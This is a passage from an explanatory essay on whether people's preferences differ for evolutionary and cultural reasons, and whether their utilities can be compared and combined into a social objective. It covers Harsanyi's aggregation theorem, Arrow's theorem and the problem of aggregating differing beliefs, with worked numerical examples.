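None of the 12 tests for a link with number of children was significant at the usual 5% level, but that doesn't rule out important selection. If each extra standard deviation of a trait brings 5% more children and the trait's heritability is 40%, the population average rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation, or 2 standard deviations in 100 generations. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Participants had 3.55 children on average, so 5% is about 0.18 children. The estimated effect of extraversion was three times as large and was only borderline significant.

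A true absence of any link between a trait and reproduction would also fit more than one explanation. The trait may have no effect on reproduction, in which case chance determines whether its variants spread, a process called neutral drift. Or selection may be holding the variants in balance, as with hawks and doves, so that they reproduce equally well.

In an exploratory analysis, mothers whose adult children were more agreeable had raised more children to age five, but agreeable men in the current generation had no more children than other men. Selection may have changed, with agreeableness helping people reproduce in the forest but not on the reservation. Bailey and colleagues also suggest that agreeable children may simply demand less of their mothers.

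Among 33 couples, partners resembled each other in conscientiousness (a correlation of 0.41) and openness (0.43). This could help preserve variation if similar partners stay together longer and have more children, but the study didn't test whether they do.

### Could the differences be accumulated mutations?

Mutation may keep replacing harmful variants as selection removes them. Suppose a harmful version of a gene arises in one of every 100,000 copies per generation, and each harmful copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 1%. The harmful version settles at a frequency of about 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in 1,000. If 1,000 such genes affect caution, the average person, with two copies of each gene, carries about two harmful versions. Some people carry none and others carry five, so people differ in caution even though selection acts against all of these variants.

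This explanation predicts that rare variants account for much of the heritability, because selection keeps harmful variants rare. It also predicts that inbreeding has an effect, because children of related parents more often inherit the same harmful variant from both parents. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that rare variants may account for most of the genetic effects on personality, and that inbred people tend to have less socially desirable traits.

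However, socially undesirable traits don't necessarily lead people to have fewer children. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023) point out in *The evolution of personality disorders* that a trait can cause distress and still help its carrier survive or reproduce. For example, childhood anxiety and similar tendencies predict 3–9% fewer injuries later in life. If inbreeding made people more anxious, we would still need to know whether the extra anxiety led them to have fewer children.

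The gap between twin and genomic estimates of heritability is only weak evidence that rare mutations contribute to differences in preferences. Rare variants would widen the gap, but so would poor survey questions or twin studies that overestimate heritability. Even if rare variants explain the gap, they could persist for reasons other than a balance between mutation and selection.

### Circumstances and culture

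Some differences may come from people adjusting to where they live. In a simple model by Robson and Robalino, when population size is stable, selection favours discounting offspring born a year later by roughly the yearly risk of death, so people who face a 2% risk should discount by about 2%. They argue that people would do best to adjust their patience when these conditions change, so everyone could inherit the same rule and still differ in patience.

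Culture could produce similar patterns. In the global survey, people were more patient in countries with more individualistic cultures, with a correlation of 0.65. Robson and Robalino also cite a finding that populations differ more in their preferences the longer ago their ancestors separated. But both genes and customs can diverge during a long separation, so this finding can't separate their effects.

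Several of these processes could operate at once, but different findings would support each of them.

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Selection favours rare types | Cautious people have more children than bold people where caution is rare, and fewer where it is common |
| Selection varies over place or time | The same trait increases the number of children in some conditions and reduces it in others |
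| Mutation–selection balance | People with more rare mutations shift towards the end of the trait with fewer children |
| Neutral drift | Very large studies find no effect on reproduction in any conditions |
| Adjustment to circumstances | Migrants' patience changes with the risks they face |
| Culture | Adopted children resemble their adoptive parents |

Selection for variation is a plausible explanation of why people want different things, but it lacks direct support because no study described here has made the comparison in the first row for human preferences.

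### Does the case against a shared function need selection?

The case against a shared utility function depends only on the claim that people differ. If two people consistently demand different sure payments in place of the same gamble, no single vNM function over money describes everyone. This holds even if their difference came from harmful mutations, chance or upbringing. The claim that selection favoured the difference is part of the first step of the four-step argument, and the third step does not depend on it.

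A follower of Stigler and Becker could still say that people share tastes at a deeper level and differ only in their circumstances. But if the twin estimates are roughly right, different upbringings can't explain all the variation in risk aversion, so the follower would have to show that the genes involved affect people's abilities but not their tastes. There is some evidence for this. In nearly every country in the global survey, people who considered themselves good at maths were more patient and more willing to take risks. If they are better at working out what the offers are worth, part of the inherited difference in choices is a difference in ability.

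## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Choices among lotteries can show that two people have different utility functions, but not which of them has more at stake. Comparing their stakes requires a common scale, and so does calculating the total in the four-step argument.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three kinds of comparison. We might compare levels, judging that one person is better off than another, or gains and losses, judging that one person gains twice as much from a change as another loses. We might also compare each person's utility with a shared zero, such as the line between pleasure and pain. Adding up utilities for a fixed group of people requires only comparing gains and losses, but helping whoever is worst off requires comparing levels.

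### Why choices leave the unit open

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that no one could tell as long as the difference applied "in a like ratio in all directions" (quoted in Levy and Peart, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, 2016). This is the rescaling problem again, except that multiplying someone's utility numbers by a thousand now describes a real difference in feeling.

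Lionel Robbins added in 1932 that looking inward doesn't help, because nobody can look into anyone else's mind. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", he wrote, and most economists came to agree. His later view was milder. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". An article on Mises Wire, a website of the Austrian school of economics, points out that the comment did not dismiss comparisons as meaningless.

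People behave as if they could compare their utilities. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) describes two children, Adam and Eve, who must share one can of soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve moderately likes tomato soup and is indifferent to chowder. Both accept that Adam cares more, so they choose the chowder.

More evidence about the children wouldn't by itself refute Jevons. List supposes that we could observe facial expressions, heart rates and neural activity as well as choices. If Adam grimaces at the tomato soup with a strength of 6, he could be feeling 3 units of disgust and showing each with a strength of 2, or feeling 30 units and showing each with a strength of 0.2. To compare him with Eve, we have to assume that both children turn feelings into grimaces at the same rate.

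John Harsanyi defended this assumption as good scientific method. He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic can reply that we have no more scientific reason to assume hidden sameness. Harsanyi's principle is also least helpful for heterogeneous populations, where the four-step argument most depends on it, because their members often differ in their choices and expressions too.

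### The zero-to-one rule

We could try to get a common scale by giving each person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1, which doesn't require looking into anyone's mind. Each person's choices among gambles then fix the values in between, as they did for the traveller's holidays.

Suppose Hana needs a medicine to survive, Ivan would like a biscuit, and a courier has time to deliver only one of the two. If the scale covers only what is at stake for each person, getting the medicine raises Hana's utility from 0 to 1, and getting the biscuit raises Ivan's by the same amount. Either delivery adds 1 to the total, so the rule gives the courier no reason to choose the medicine over the biscuit.

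The result changes if we add Ivan's own death to his list of options. Suppose he would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death to get the biscuit. Death now has a value of 0 for him, the biscuit 1, and going without 0.999999. Getting the biscuit therefore adds only 0.000001, and the medicine easily outweighs it.

*The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995) argues that the scale should cover everything a person has conceived of, not only the options available. This handles Hana's case, but it makes the comparison depend on people's imaginations. Suppose Jana has the same illness as Hana, but has read about a form of torture that she considers far worse than death. She is indifferent between dying for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of the torture.

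| | Worst outcome considered | Value of death | Gain from the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Death | 0 | 1 |
| Jana | Torture | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Saving Hana now counts as much as saving ten people like Jana, even though nobody is going to torture anyone.

Hausman accepts that such results are implausible, but maintains that the rule is the only correct way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither's preferences can be better satisfied than the other's. Hausman therefore blames the implausible results on the idea that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. Weintraub, in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that the arguments fail to show that this is the only possible rule. The rule also requires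 each person's scale to have a top and a bottom, so it cannot set a zero point for someone who can always imagine something worse.

Sevilla (2009) raises a further objection in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*. Suppose two people each have the option they would choose above all others, but one is depressed and the other is happy. Under the rule, they are equally well off. Someone who relies on choices alone can't reply that nobody would be depressed with their best option, because that is a claim about mental states, which the rule was meant to avoid.

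### Imagining life as someone else

Harsanyi proposed comparing people's utilities by asking what an observer would prefer if she could be any of them, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Economists call these "extended preferences". In the cable car example, the observer imagines an even chance of being the friend who is terrified of heights or the one who enjoys the view. If she would rather that nobody rode, she has implicitly judged that the first friend would lose more from the ride than the second would gain. A single vNM function represents all her preferences, so it measures both friends' gains and losses in the same unit.

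It is hard to say whose preferences these are. Hausman points out that an observer might prefer one life because it is nobler, even if the person living it is worse off. If she prefers it because she thinks the person is better off, her preference rests on the comparison it was supposed to justify. Sevilla likewise objects that the method assumes an observer with perfect sympathy, who already knows what other people's lives are like from the inside. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, argues that the method also fails for traits an observer can't take on without ceasing to be herself. If she tries to imagine having had different parents and another childhood, she may no longer be imagining herself.

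Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees that rational ethics would have little content if people's utilities could not be compared. He thinks biological evolution can explain why people have the kind of preferences Harsanyi described. Mothers often care more for their children than for themselves, and people sympathise to varying degrees with spouses, friends and neighbours. This explains why an observer would care about other people, but not why her picture of their feelings would be accurate. A mother who hates cold water may sympathise intensely with a child who is enjoying the sea, yet misjudge what the child feels.

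Alvin Goldman concentrated on whether people compare utilities accurately. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) attributes to him the claims that ordinary people compare utilities by simulating other minds and that simulation is reliable. A parent deciding about the soup imagines being Adam with a bowl of tomato soup, then imagines being Eve with a bowl of chowder, and compares the two reactions. Both reactions occur in the parent's mind, so they are on one scale. But they match what the children feel only if all three minds turn similar inputs into feelings of similar strength. If Eve's feelings are ten times as strong as the parent's, the parent will underestimate them and never find out. Goldman therefore needed independent reasons to think that people's minds are alike, and he looked for them in natural selection.

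### Ratings and noticeable steps

Researchers who study happiness usually ask people to rate it, often from 0 to 10. If one person answers 5 and another 7, the second person may be happier, or may just give higher ratings for the same level of happiness.

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people use such scales in much the same way. He thinks people probably don't differ greatly in how intensely they can feel, because each species presumably evolved a range of sensitivity that helps it survive. People who can't feel pain, for example, are at a severe disadvantage. Any remaining differences should be random, so they should cancel out when researchers compare the averages of large groups.

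Critics reply that people may attach different values to the same number even on a fixed scale. One person might take 10 to mean the best day they expect to have, and another the best life anyone could have. Plant's point about averages answers part of this, but only if the size of people's units is unrelated to what the researchers are comparing. Suppose a point on the scale is worth 0.5 units of happiness to half the population and 1.5 units to the other half. If a policy raises 1,000 randomly chosen people by one point and lowers another 1,000 by one point, the gains and losses nearly cancel. If everyone who gains has the smaller unit and everyone who loses has the larger, the policy adds 500 units and takes away 1,500, although the average rating stays the same.

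Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, prefers Edgeworth's unit, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Ng argues that these units count equally for everyone, and derives this from the principle that society is better off if at least half the population notices an improvement and nobody notices a loss.

The derivation works with as few as four people. Suppose A and B each gain one step, slightly less than they can notice, while C and D each lose one. By the principle, a slightly larger gain would raise social welfare and a slightly larger loss would lower it, so at the boundary social welfare stays the same. It also stays the same if A and C then gain a step while B and D lose one. B and C are now back where they started, A is two steps up and D is two steps down. Since social welfare hasn't changed, a step must count the same for A as for D.

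But the majority principle is an ethical one, and it doesn't establish that a step feels the same to everyone. Suppose Fay can tell apart 40 levels of comfort between hunger and fullness, and Gus only 20. On Ng's scale, a meal is worth twice as much to Fay. She may well enjoy it more, or she may just be better at telling similar feelings apart.

### Did selection make people's scales alike?

Goldman credited Roy Sorensen with the idea that selection has made people "hyper-similar". Sorensen argued that people close to the average are better at understanding others by empathy, so they prosper and leave more descendants. This makes the next generation more alike and empathy more accurate still. Being common is an advantage here, unlike in the hawk–dove game, where a strategy does better when it is rare.

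However, empathy could bring these benefits without revealing anyone's unit of utility. Predicting what a neighbour will do requires knowing what the neighbour prefers, and how strongly compared with other things. Doubling all the neighbour's utilities would not change the prediction.

Goldman and others only sketched the evolutionary argument, so Schulz reconstructs it in more detail by comparing minds with livers. Everyone needs a working liver, and if one way of working is best, selection should bring everyone close to it. Humans also share fairly recent ancestors, and their genes differ by only about 0.1%. If the way people evaluate things is like the liver in this respect, they might want different things according to their circumstances but still value them on the same scale.

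Schulz finds three faults in the argument. One is that even if people are broadly similar, the remaining differences may matter. Most sugar maple leaves are between 3 and 6 inches across, so two typical leaves can differ by a factor of two. The same difference between people's units of utility would be enough to change which option has the higher total in many cases.

Selection also leads everyone to the same value only if fitness has a single peak. If fitness is equally high across a range of values, selection doesn't favour any one of them. If there are several peaks, populations may settle on different ones depending on chance and where they started. Schulz mentions that people in the Tibetan highlands produce haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, differently from other populations.

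The unit of utility seems especially likely to lie on a plateau. Plant's example is persuasive because a person who felt no pain would burn their hands and walk on broken bones. But a person who felt every pleasure and pain at half strength would still make the same choices as everyone else. Selection acts on utilities through behaviour, so it would not remove that person's genes. It might if, for instance, stronger feelings used more energy, but someone would have to show that they do.

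Schulz's third objection is that people learn much of what they want from those around them. We may have inherited a capacity to pick up our culture's preferences, rather than one universal set of preferences. Shared ancestry would then be weak evidence of how similar people's utilities are, because cultural preferences need not have mixed across the whole species for long. Schulz allows that biology may explain more about felt pleasure than about evaluation in the broader sense, so the argument from similarity could still have some force for someone who, like Bentham, equates utility with pleasure.

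### How stories could teach a zero and a unit

Schulz then argues that some comparisons are possible after all, because people could learn both a zero and a unit from their culture's stories, songs and rituals. Someone who grows up hearing that pain is unavoidable and pleasure rare would learn a different zero from someone who hears that life should be free of pain. Someone who learns to ignore anything short of serious injury would have a larger unit than someone who learns to avoid the slightest discomfort. In the Bible, Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses comfort, while Stoic teachers recommended restraint.

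A scale that makes no difference to behaviour could still spread if it was passed on with something useful, which biologists call hitchhiking. Suppose a myth contains both a good way to farm and a calm outlook on life. The farming method helps people survive, so the myth persists, and the outlook with it.

Schulz's computer model follows one such society:

1. Ten founding families each choose one of 100 farming practices at random. Each also gets a random utility scale, which the model represents by another number out of 100.
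2. The family whose practice is closest to the best one supplies the society's myth, including its utility scale.
3. Families whose farming is closer to the best practice are more likely to reproduce. The utility scale has no effect on reproduction.
4. Children start with their parents' farming practice and scale, with small random changes. As they grow up, they shift their practice towards the best one in use and their scale towards the one in the myth.
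5. The myth's advice on farming improves a little in each generation, but its utility scale stays the same.

The rule for the scale in the fourth step is

new scale = old scale + d(1 − b) × (myth's scale − old scale).

Here b measures how attached people are to what they inherited, and d measures how closely they follow the myth's outlook as well as its farming. Both lie between 0 and 1. If b = 0.5, d = 1 and the myth's scale is 75, a child who starts at 40 moves to 57.5. Without random changes, the next generation reaches 66.25 and the one after that about 70.6.

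In one of Schulz's runs, everyone ended up between 70 and 80, and in another, between 25 and 35. The two societies had no scales in common, purely by chance. Variation within a society usually stayed low even when people paid little attention to the myth's outlook, but it became substantial when d was close to zero.

The formula explains this pattern. In each generation, the random changes have a standard deviation of 1, and learning then removes a fixed share of the distance from the myth. With b = 0.5, the standard deviation of a family line's distance from the myth settles at about 0.6 if d = 1, about 3 if d = 0.1 and about 10 if d = 0.01. Even weak learning keeps the scales fairly close together if it continues for many generations.

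The model depends on two large assumptions. Everyone in a society learns from the same myth, so some convergence is built in. The scales are also measured in the same units for every family, so the model assumes that their intensities are comparable in principle. It can explain how people might come to share a scale, but it provides no argument against the view that there is no fact about whether they do. Schulz acknowledges this limit and seeks only grounds to expect similarity, once we accept that comparisons make sense.

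Stories might also change how people express feelings without changing the feelings themselves. A Stoic upbringing could produce someone who grieves less, or someone who grieves just as much, but in private. Schulz concedes this but argues that since people can learn what to want, not just how to act, they can plausibly learn how strongly to want it.

If Schulz is right, comparisons should be easier within a culture than across cultures, and studying another society's writing, myths and art might help outsiders convert one scale into another. But sharing a country may not be enough, since people in the same country differ so much in risk-taking and patience. The intensity of their feelings may not vary in the same way, but hearing the same stories is not a good reason to assume that neighbours have the same unit. The cultural differences Schulz describes would also be a problem for Plant,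 because averaging doesn't remove systematic differences between groups.

### A brain that rescales

Sevilla hopes to solve the problem with neuroscience, by matching types of evaluative attitude to types of brain state. If the same state always went with the same strength of feeling, brain scans could provide the common scale. Robson and Robalino describe a model of the brain that complicates this hope.

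They compare utility to a voltmeter, on which the user has to choose a range before measuring. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle sticks at the top. The brain's signals are noisy, so to tell outcomes apart, it should likewise adjust its range to the outcomes it usually encounters.

In their model, a person can tell two outcomes apart only if a threshold lies between them, and otherwise has to guess. The person makes the fewest mistakes when outcomes are equally likely to fall into each interval between thresholds. With nine thresholds, this means one at each tenth of the distribution. Two outcomes then fall into the same interval 10% of the time, and the person chooses the worse one in half of those cases, or 5% of the time overall. As the number of thresholds grows, an outcome's utility approaches its percentile rank among the outcomes the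 person is used to.

Suppose Kim's daily income usually falls between 0 and 100, and Lee's between 0 and 1,000, with every amount in each range equally likely. An increase from 50 to 60 raises Kim's signal by 0.1. Lee's income has to rise from 500 to 600 to produce the same increase in signal. A scientist who treated equal signals as equal stakes would conclude that Kim's extra 10 matters as much as Lee's extra 100.

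The brain would be applying something like the zero-to-one rule to recent experience. This raises a similar problem, because a person with a sheltered life might respond to a cold cup of coffee as strongly as someone in a war zone responds to a missed meal. It also affects Ng's unit, since the thresholds are a simple model of just-noticeable differences, and the number of noticeable steps between two incomes would depend on what a person was used to.

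Comparing one person's utility at different times also becomes harder. Robson and Robalino simulated someone whose outcomes improved permanently, from an average of 0.5 to about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average utility rose sharply at first but fell back to its original level as the thresholds moved. If the signal is all that matters, the improvement did this person no lasting good, so anyone who thinks they are still better off must be relying on some other measure of welfare.

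A hedonist could accept the first conclusion and say that Lee feels the loss of 100 as much as Kim feels the loss of 10. The model is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that the signal is pleasure. Even if two people's signals have the same range, their feelings may differ in strength, just as two radios with volume dials marked from 0 to 10 may differ in loudness.

### When a rough scale is enough

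None of these methods yields an exact unit, but many comparisons don't need one. Ng asks the reader to imagine being bitten by a harmless ant and then being thrown into boiling water. Most people will agree that the boiling water would be at least a hundred times worse for you than the bite would be for me. If the boiling water is 100,000 times as bad as the bite for each of us, then my bite could be worse than your burns only if I felt everything more than 100,000 times as strongly as you do, which is far more than Jevons's thousandfold difference.

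The courier's decision is just as robust. The biscuit is worth a millionth of Ivan's life to him, so Hana should get the medicine unless Ivan's survival matters more than a million times as much to him as hers does to her. But when the stakes are close, as in the earlier conflict between 1 and 0.8, an error of just over 25% in one person's unit is enough to change the answer. Our evidence about other people's feelings is rarely that precise, so a rough scale will leave many ordinary conflicts undecided.

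A committed sceptic will say that even a rough scale has no fact to approximate. List's answer draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's view of translation. Quine thought that the evidence of how people speak is always compatible with more than one translation, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. People still translate successfully by following shared conventions. List thinks we can also use conventions to compare utilities, either by assuming that similar expressions go with similar feelings, or by agreeing that certain conditions, such as severe deprivation, have the same utility for everyone.

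People arguing over whose loss is greater may still disagree about which convention to adopt. If Quine's view carries over to utility, no evidence about their minds can settle that disagreement.

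## Can one social objective be built from different utilities?

Someone can build a coherent social objective from what people want even if those people have different utility functions and don't agree on how to compare their utilities. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that any social ranking that meets a few conditions is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His conditions don't require people to want the same things.

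### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles meet the axioms of expected utility theory, so each person i has a vNM utility function uᵢ.
- The social ranking of gambles meets the same axioms, so it has a vNM function of its own, W.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent between them too.

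It follows that

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + c,

where each wᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant. These assumptions allow zero or negative weights. The weights are positive if society must also prefer a gamble whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Economists call requirements of this kind, under which society follows unanimous preferences, Pareto principles.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the theorem holds with an example of dividing fruit between two people. Suppose Mia and Noel both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility 0.6 for Mia, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Noel. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The example then compares two gambles on a fair coin.

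| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Mia gets an apple, Noel a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Gamble 2 | Mia gets an apple, Noel a coconut | Mia gets a coconut, Noel a strawberry |

In both gambles, Mia has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Noel has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so society must be too. Society values a gamble at its expected utility, so

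½·W(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·W(apple, coconut) + ½·W(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving Mia an apple and Noel a strawberry is the sum of a part for Mia and a part for Noel.

When Noel gets a coconut whatever happens, only Mia's preferences matter. An apple is worth as much to her as a 60% chance of a banana, so W(apple, coconut) = 0.6·w₁, where w₁ is the social value of giving Mia a banana and Noel a coconut. By the same reasoning, Noel's part is 0.5·w₂, so the total is 0.6·w₁ + 0.5·w₂.

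The weights add up to 1 in this example because two bananas are worth 1, but the theorem doesn't determine how to split that total between Mia and Noel. When there is one banana and one coconut, Mia should get the banana if w₁ is above 0.5, and Noel should get it if w₁ is below. Choosing the weights requires a way of comparing utilities, such as those in the previous section, or a moral judgement.

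Mia and Noel have different utility functions, but a social objective can still be built by weighting them. If anything, there are too many possible objectives, one for each set of weights.

The assumptions are open to question, though. Suppose we replace the apple and the strawberry in the two gambles with bananas. Gamble 1 then always leaves Mia and Noel equally well off, while Gamble 2 always gives one of them the best fruit and the other the worst. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer Gamble 1, even though neither Mia nor Noel does. Greaves accepts this as a principled reason to reject the unanimity assumption.

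The economist Peter Diamond questioned whether society should follow expected utility theory. If Mia and Noel have equal claims to one banana, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to Mia. But if society is indifferent about who gets the banana, the coin toss has the same expected utility as giving it to Mia. A defender of Harsanyi could answer that unfair treatment is part of the outcome and makes it worse, but would then have to treat "Mia gets the banana after a fair toss" and "Mia gets the banana without a toss" as different outcomes.

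### Is the sum a total of well-being?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's formula adds up vNM utilities. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that a person's vNM utility may not rise in proportion to their well-being. Suppose it is the square root of their well-being, and society can give two people 5 units of well-being each or give one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 either way, but the sum of vNM utilities is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 for the equal division and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 for the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula favours the equal division. Adding up these utilities is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

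The square root also describes an attitude to risk. A person with this function prefers 5 units of well-being for certain (utility 2.24) to an even chance of 10 or nothing (expected utility 1.58). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's theorem therefore ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. To reach utilitarianism, we would have to add that a prospect is better for someone whenever its expected well-being is higher. Then staking all your well-being on a double-or-nothing coin toss would be exactly as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people would accept at first sight.

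Differences in attitudes to risk can cause trouble here. Suppose well-being can be compared between people, and Olga's vNM utility equals her well-being while Paul's is the square root of his. Harsanyi's formula gives

W = a·(Olga's well-being) + b·√(Paul's well-being).

If society is impartial, it shouldn't matter which of them has 1 unit and which has none, so a = b. It also shouldn't matter which has 4 units and which has none, so 4a = 2b. Both equations can hold only if a and b are zero. Adding impartiality to Harsanyi's assumptions therefore requires everyone to have the same attitude to risks in well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk don't find this credible, but suggest that if there has to be a single attitude, indifference to risk is the natural candidate because it neither favors nor avoids risk.

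Heller and Nehama's mixed population doesn't necessarily conflict with that requirement, since their model concerns gambles over offspring, not over well-being. Similarly, Paul may be more cautious than Olga with money because each extra pound adds less to his well-being, even if they have the same attitude to risks in well-being. To check this, we would need to measure well-being without using gambles.

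Greaves doubts that there is any such independent measure for Harsanyi to ignore. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. She compares this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could mean twice the length, face area or volume. If two boxes have the same shape and one is twice as long, it has four times the face area and eight times the volume.

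Health involves a similar choice of measures. Suppose someone thinks two years with a certain illness are as good as one healthy year, and would accept at most a 20% risk of immediate death for a cure. If full health is 1 and death is 0, life with the illness has a value of 0.5 based on the trade-off between years, but 0.8 based on the gamble. If two people with these preferences have the illness, their total is 1 on the first measure and 1.6 on the second. Curing one of them in a way that kills the other would give a total of 1 on either measure. That is as good as leaving both ill on the first measure, but much worse on the second.

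If our ordinary idea of well-being doesn't favour either measure, Harsanyi can choose the one based on gambles and fairly call the result utilitarian. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi establishes only a weighted form of utilitarianism, because a common scale is missing. Her reply is less persuasive to someone who thinks, as Bentham did, that pleasure has a definite amount. For that person, whether vNM utility matches that amount is a question of fact, and Sen's objection still applies.

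Harsanyi also had an argument for a sum that didn't rely on gambles. Marcus Fleming had shown in 1952 that a social ranking has to be based on a sum if other people's situations make no difference to which option is better when a choice affects only two people. The result needs at least three people and some technical conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it by taking a small gain for one person as the unit and counting how many equally valuable gains each of the others has. If Mia's first slice of apple matters as much as Noel's first two strawberries, each of those gains counts as one unit. But the unit comes from a judgement about what matters morally, so we can't use this method to check whether that judgement is right.

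### When we know only how people rank the options

Harsanyi relied on people's choices among gambles. Building a social objective is harder if we know only each person's ranking of the options. The three colleagues from earlier could choose between two meeting dates by majority vote, but this method can fail when there is a third date.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
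| Colleague 1 | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Colleague 2 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday |
| Colleague 3 | Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday |

Monday beats Tuesday, Tuesday beats Wednesday, and Wednesday beats Monday, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no date is best. If the colleagues vote on two dates and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result.

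The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
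- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences society always follows.
- The social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets every condition except the ban on cycles. A rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking never produces a cycle, but it breaks the independence condition. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind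 about whether A is better than B.

Arrow's theorem doesn't contradict Harsanyi's. Harsanyi considered one group of people with their actual preferences, so he could leave open how the weights would change if those preferences did. Arrow wanted one rule for all the preferences people might have, and the independence condition requires that rule to rank two options the same way whenever everyone's preferences between them are the same.

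Sen showed that replacing rankings with vNM utilities doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose a rule compares Monday with Tuesday. The independence condition lets it use only the utilities of those two dates. The gap between them might be 5 for one colleague and 2 for another, but each person's units are arbitrary, so the gaps could also be 5 and 200. If the rule has to give the same answer whatever the units, it can use only the direction of each person's preference, which the rankings already contained.

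Comparing people's utilities offers a way out. Suppose we know how well off each colleague would be on a common scale.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Colleague 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Colleague 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Worst-off colleague | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle no longer prevents a choice. Monday has the highest total utility, and Wednesday gives the worst-off person the most utility. We still have to decide whether to maximize the total or the utility of the worst-off person, which is an ethical question.

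*The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) traces much of the pessimism about social objectives to the 1930s, when economists rejected comparisons of utility between people and were left with little more information than a vote provides. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) argues that even if we can compare people's utility levels as well as their gains, the rules this allows still can't take some questions about distribution into account.

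People could also grade each option as, say, good, acceptable or terrible. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left this possibility out. But the method relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" could be another's "terrible", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do. Ratings of happiness have a similar problem.

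Different tastes don't always produce cycles. Suppose three flatmates would ideally set the heating to 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. A majority prefers 20 to any colder setting, because two of them want at least 20, and to any warmer one, because two want at most 20. The economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters never produces a majority cycle if their preferences all have a single peak along the same line. So differences of degree can be easy to combine when the options also differ by degree. But many choices involve more than one dimension, as Carol and Dan's evenings did with food and company. Cycles can then return, including when developers combine people's judgements to train an AI system.

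### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities in a gamble. His result can fail when people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death.

| | First man | Second man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
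| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each man is 90% sure that he will win. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. If society follows unanimous preferences, it must prefer the duel too, even though the two men's total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

That total assumes the two men's utilities are on a common scale, but there is a problem even without that assumption. A duel is worthwhile for either man only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83%. Their chances can't both be that high, so no single belief about who will win would make both of them want to fight.

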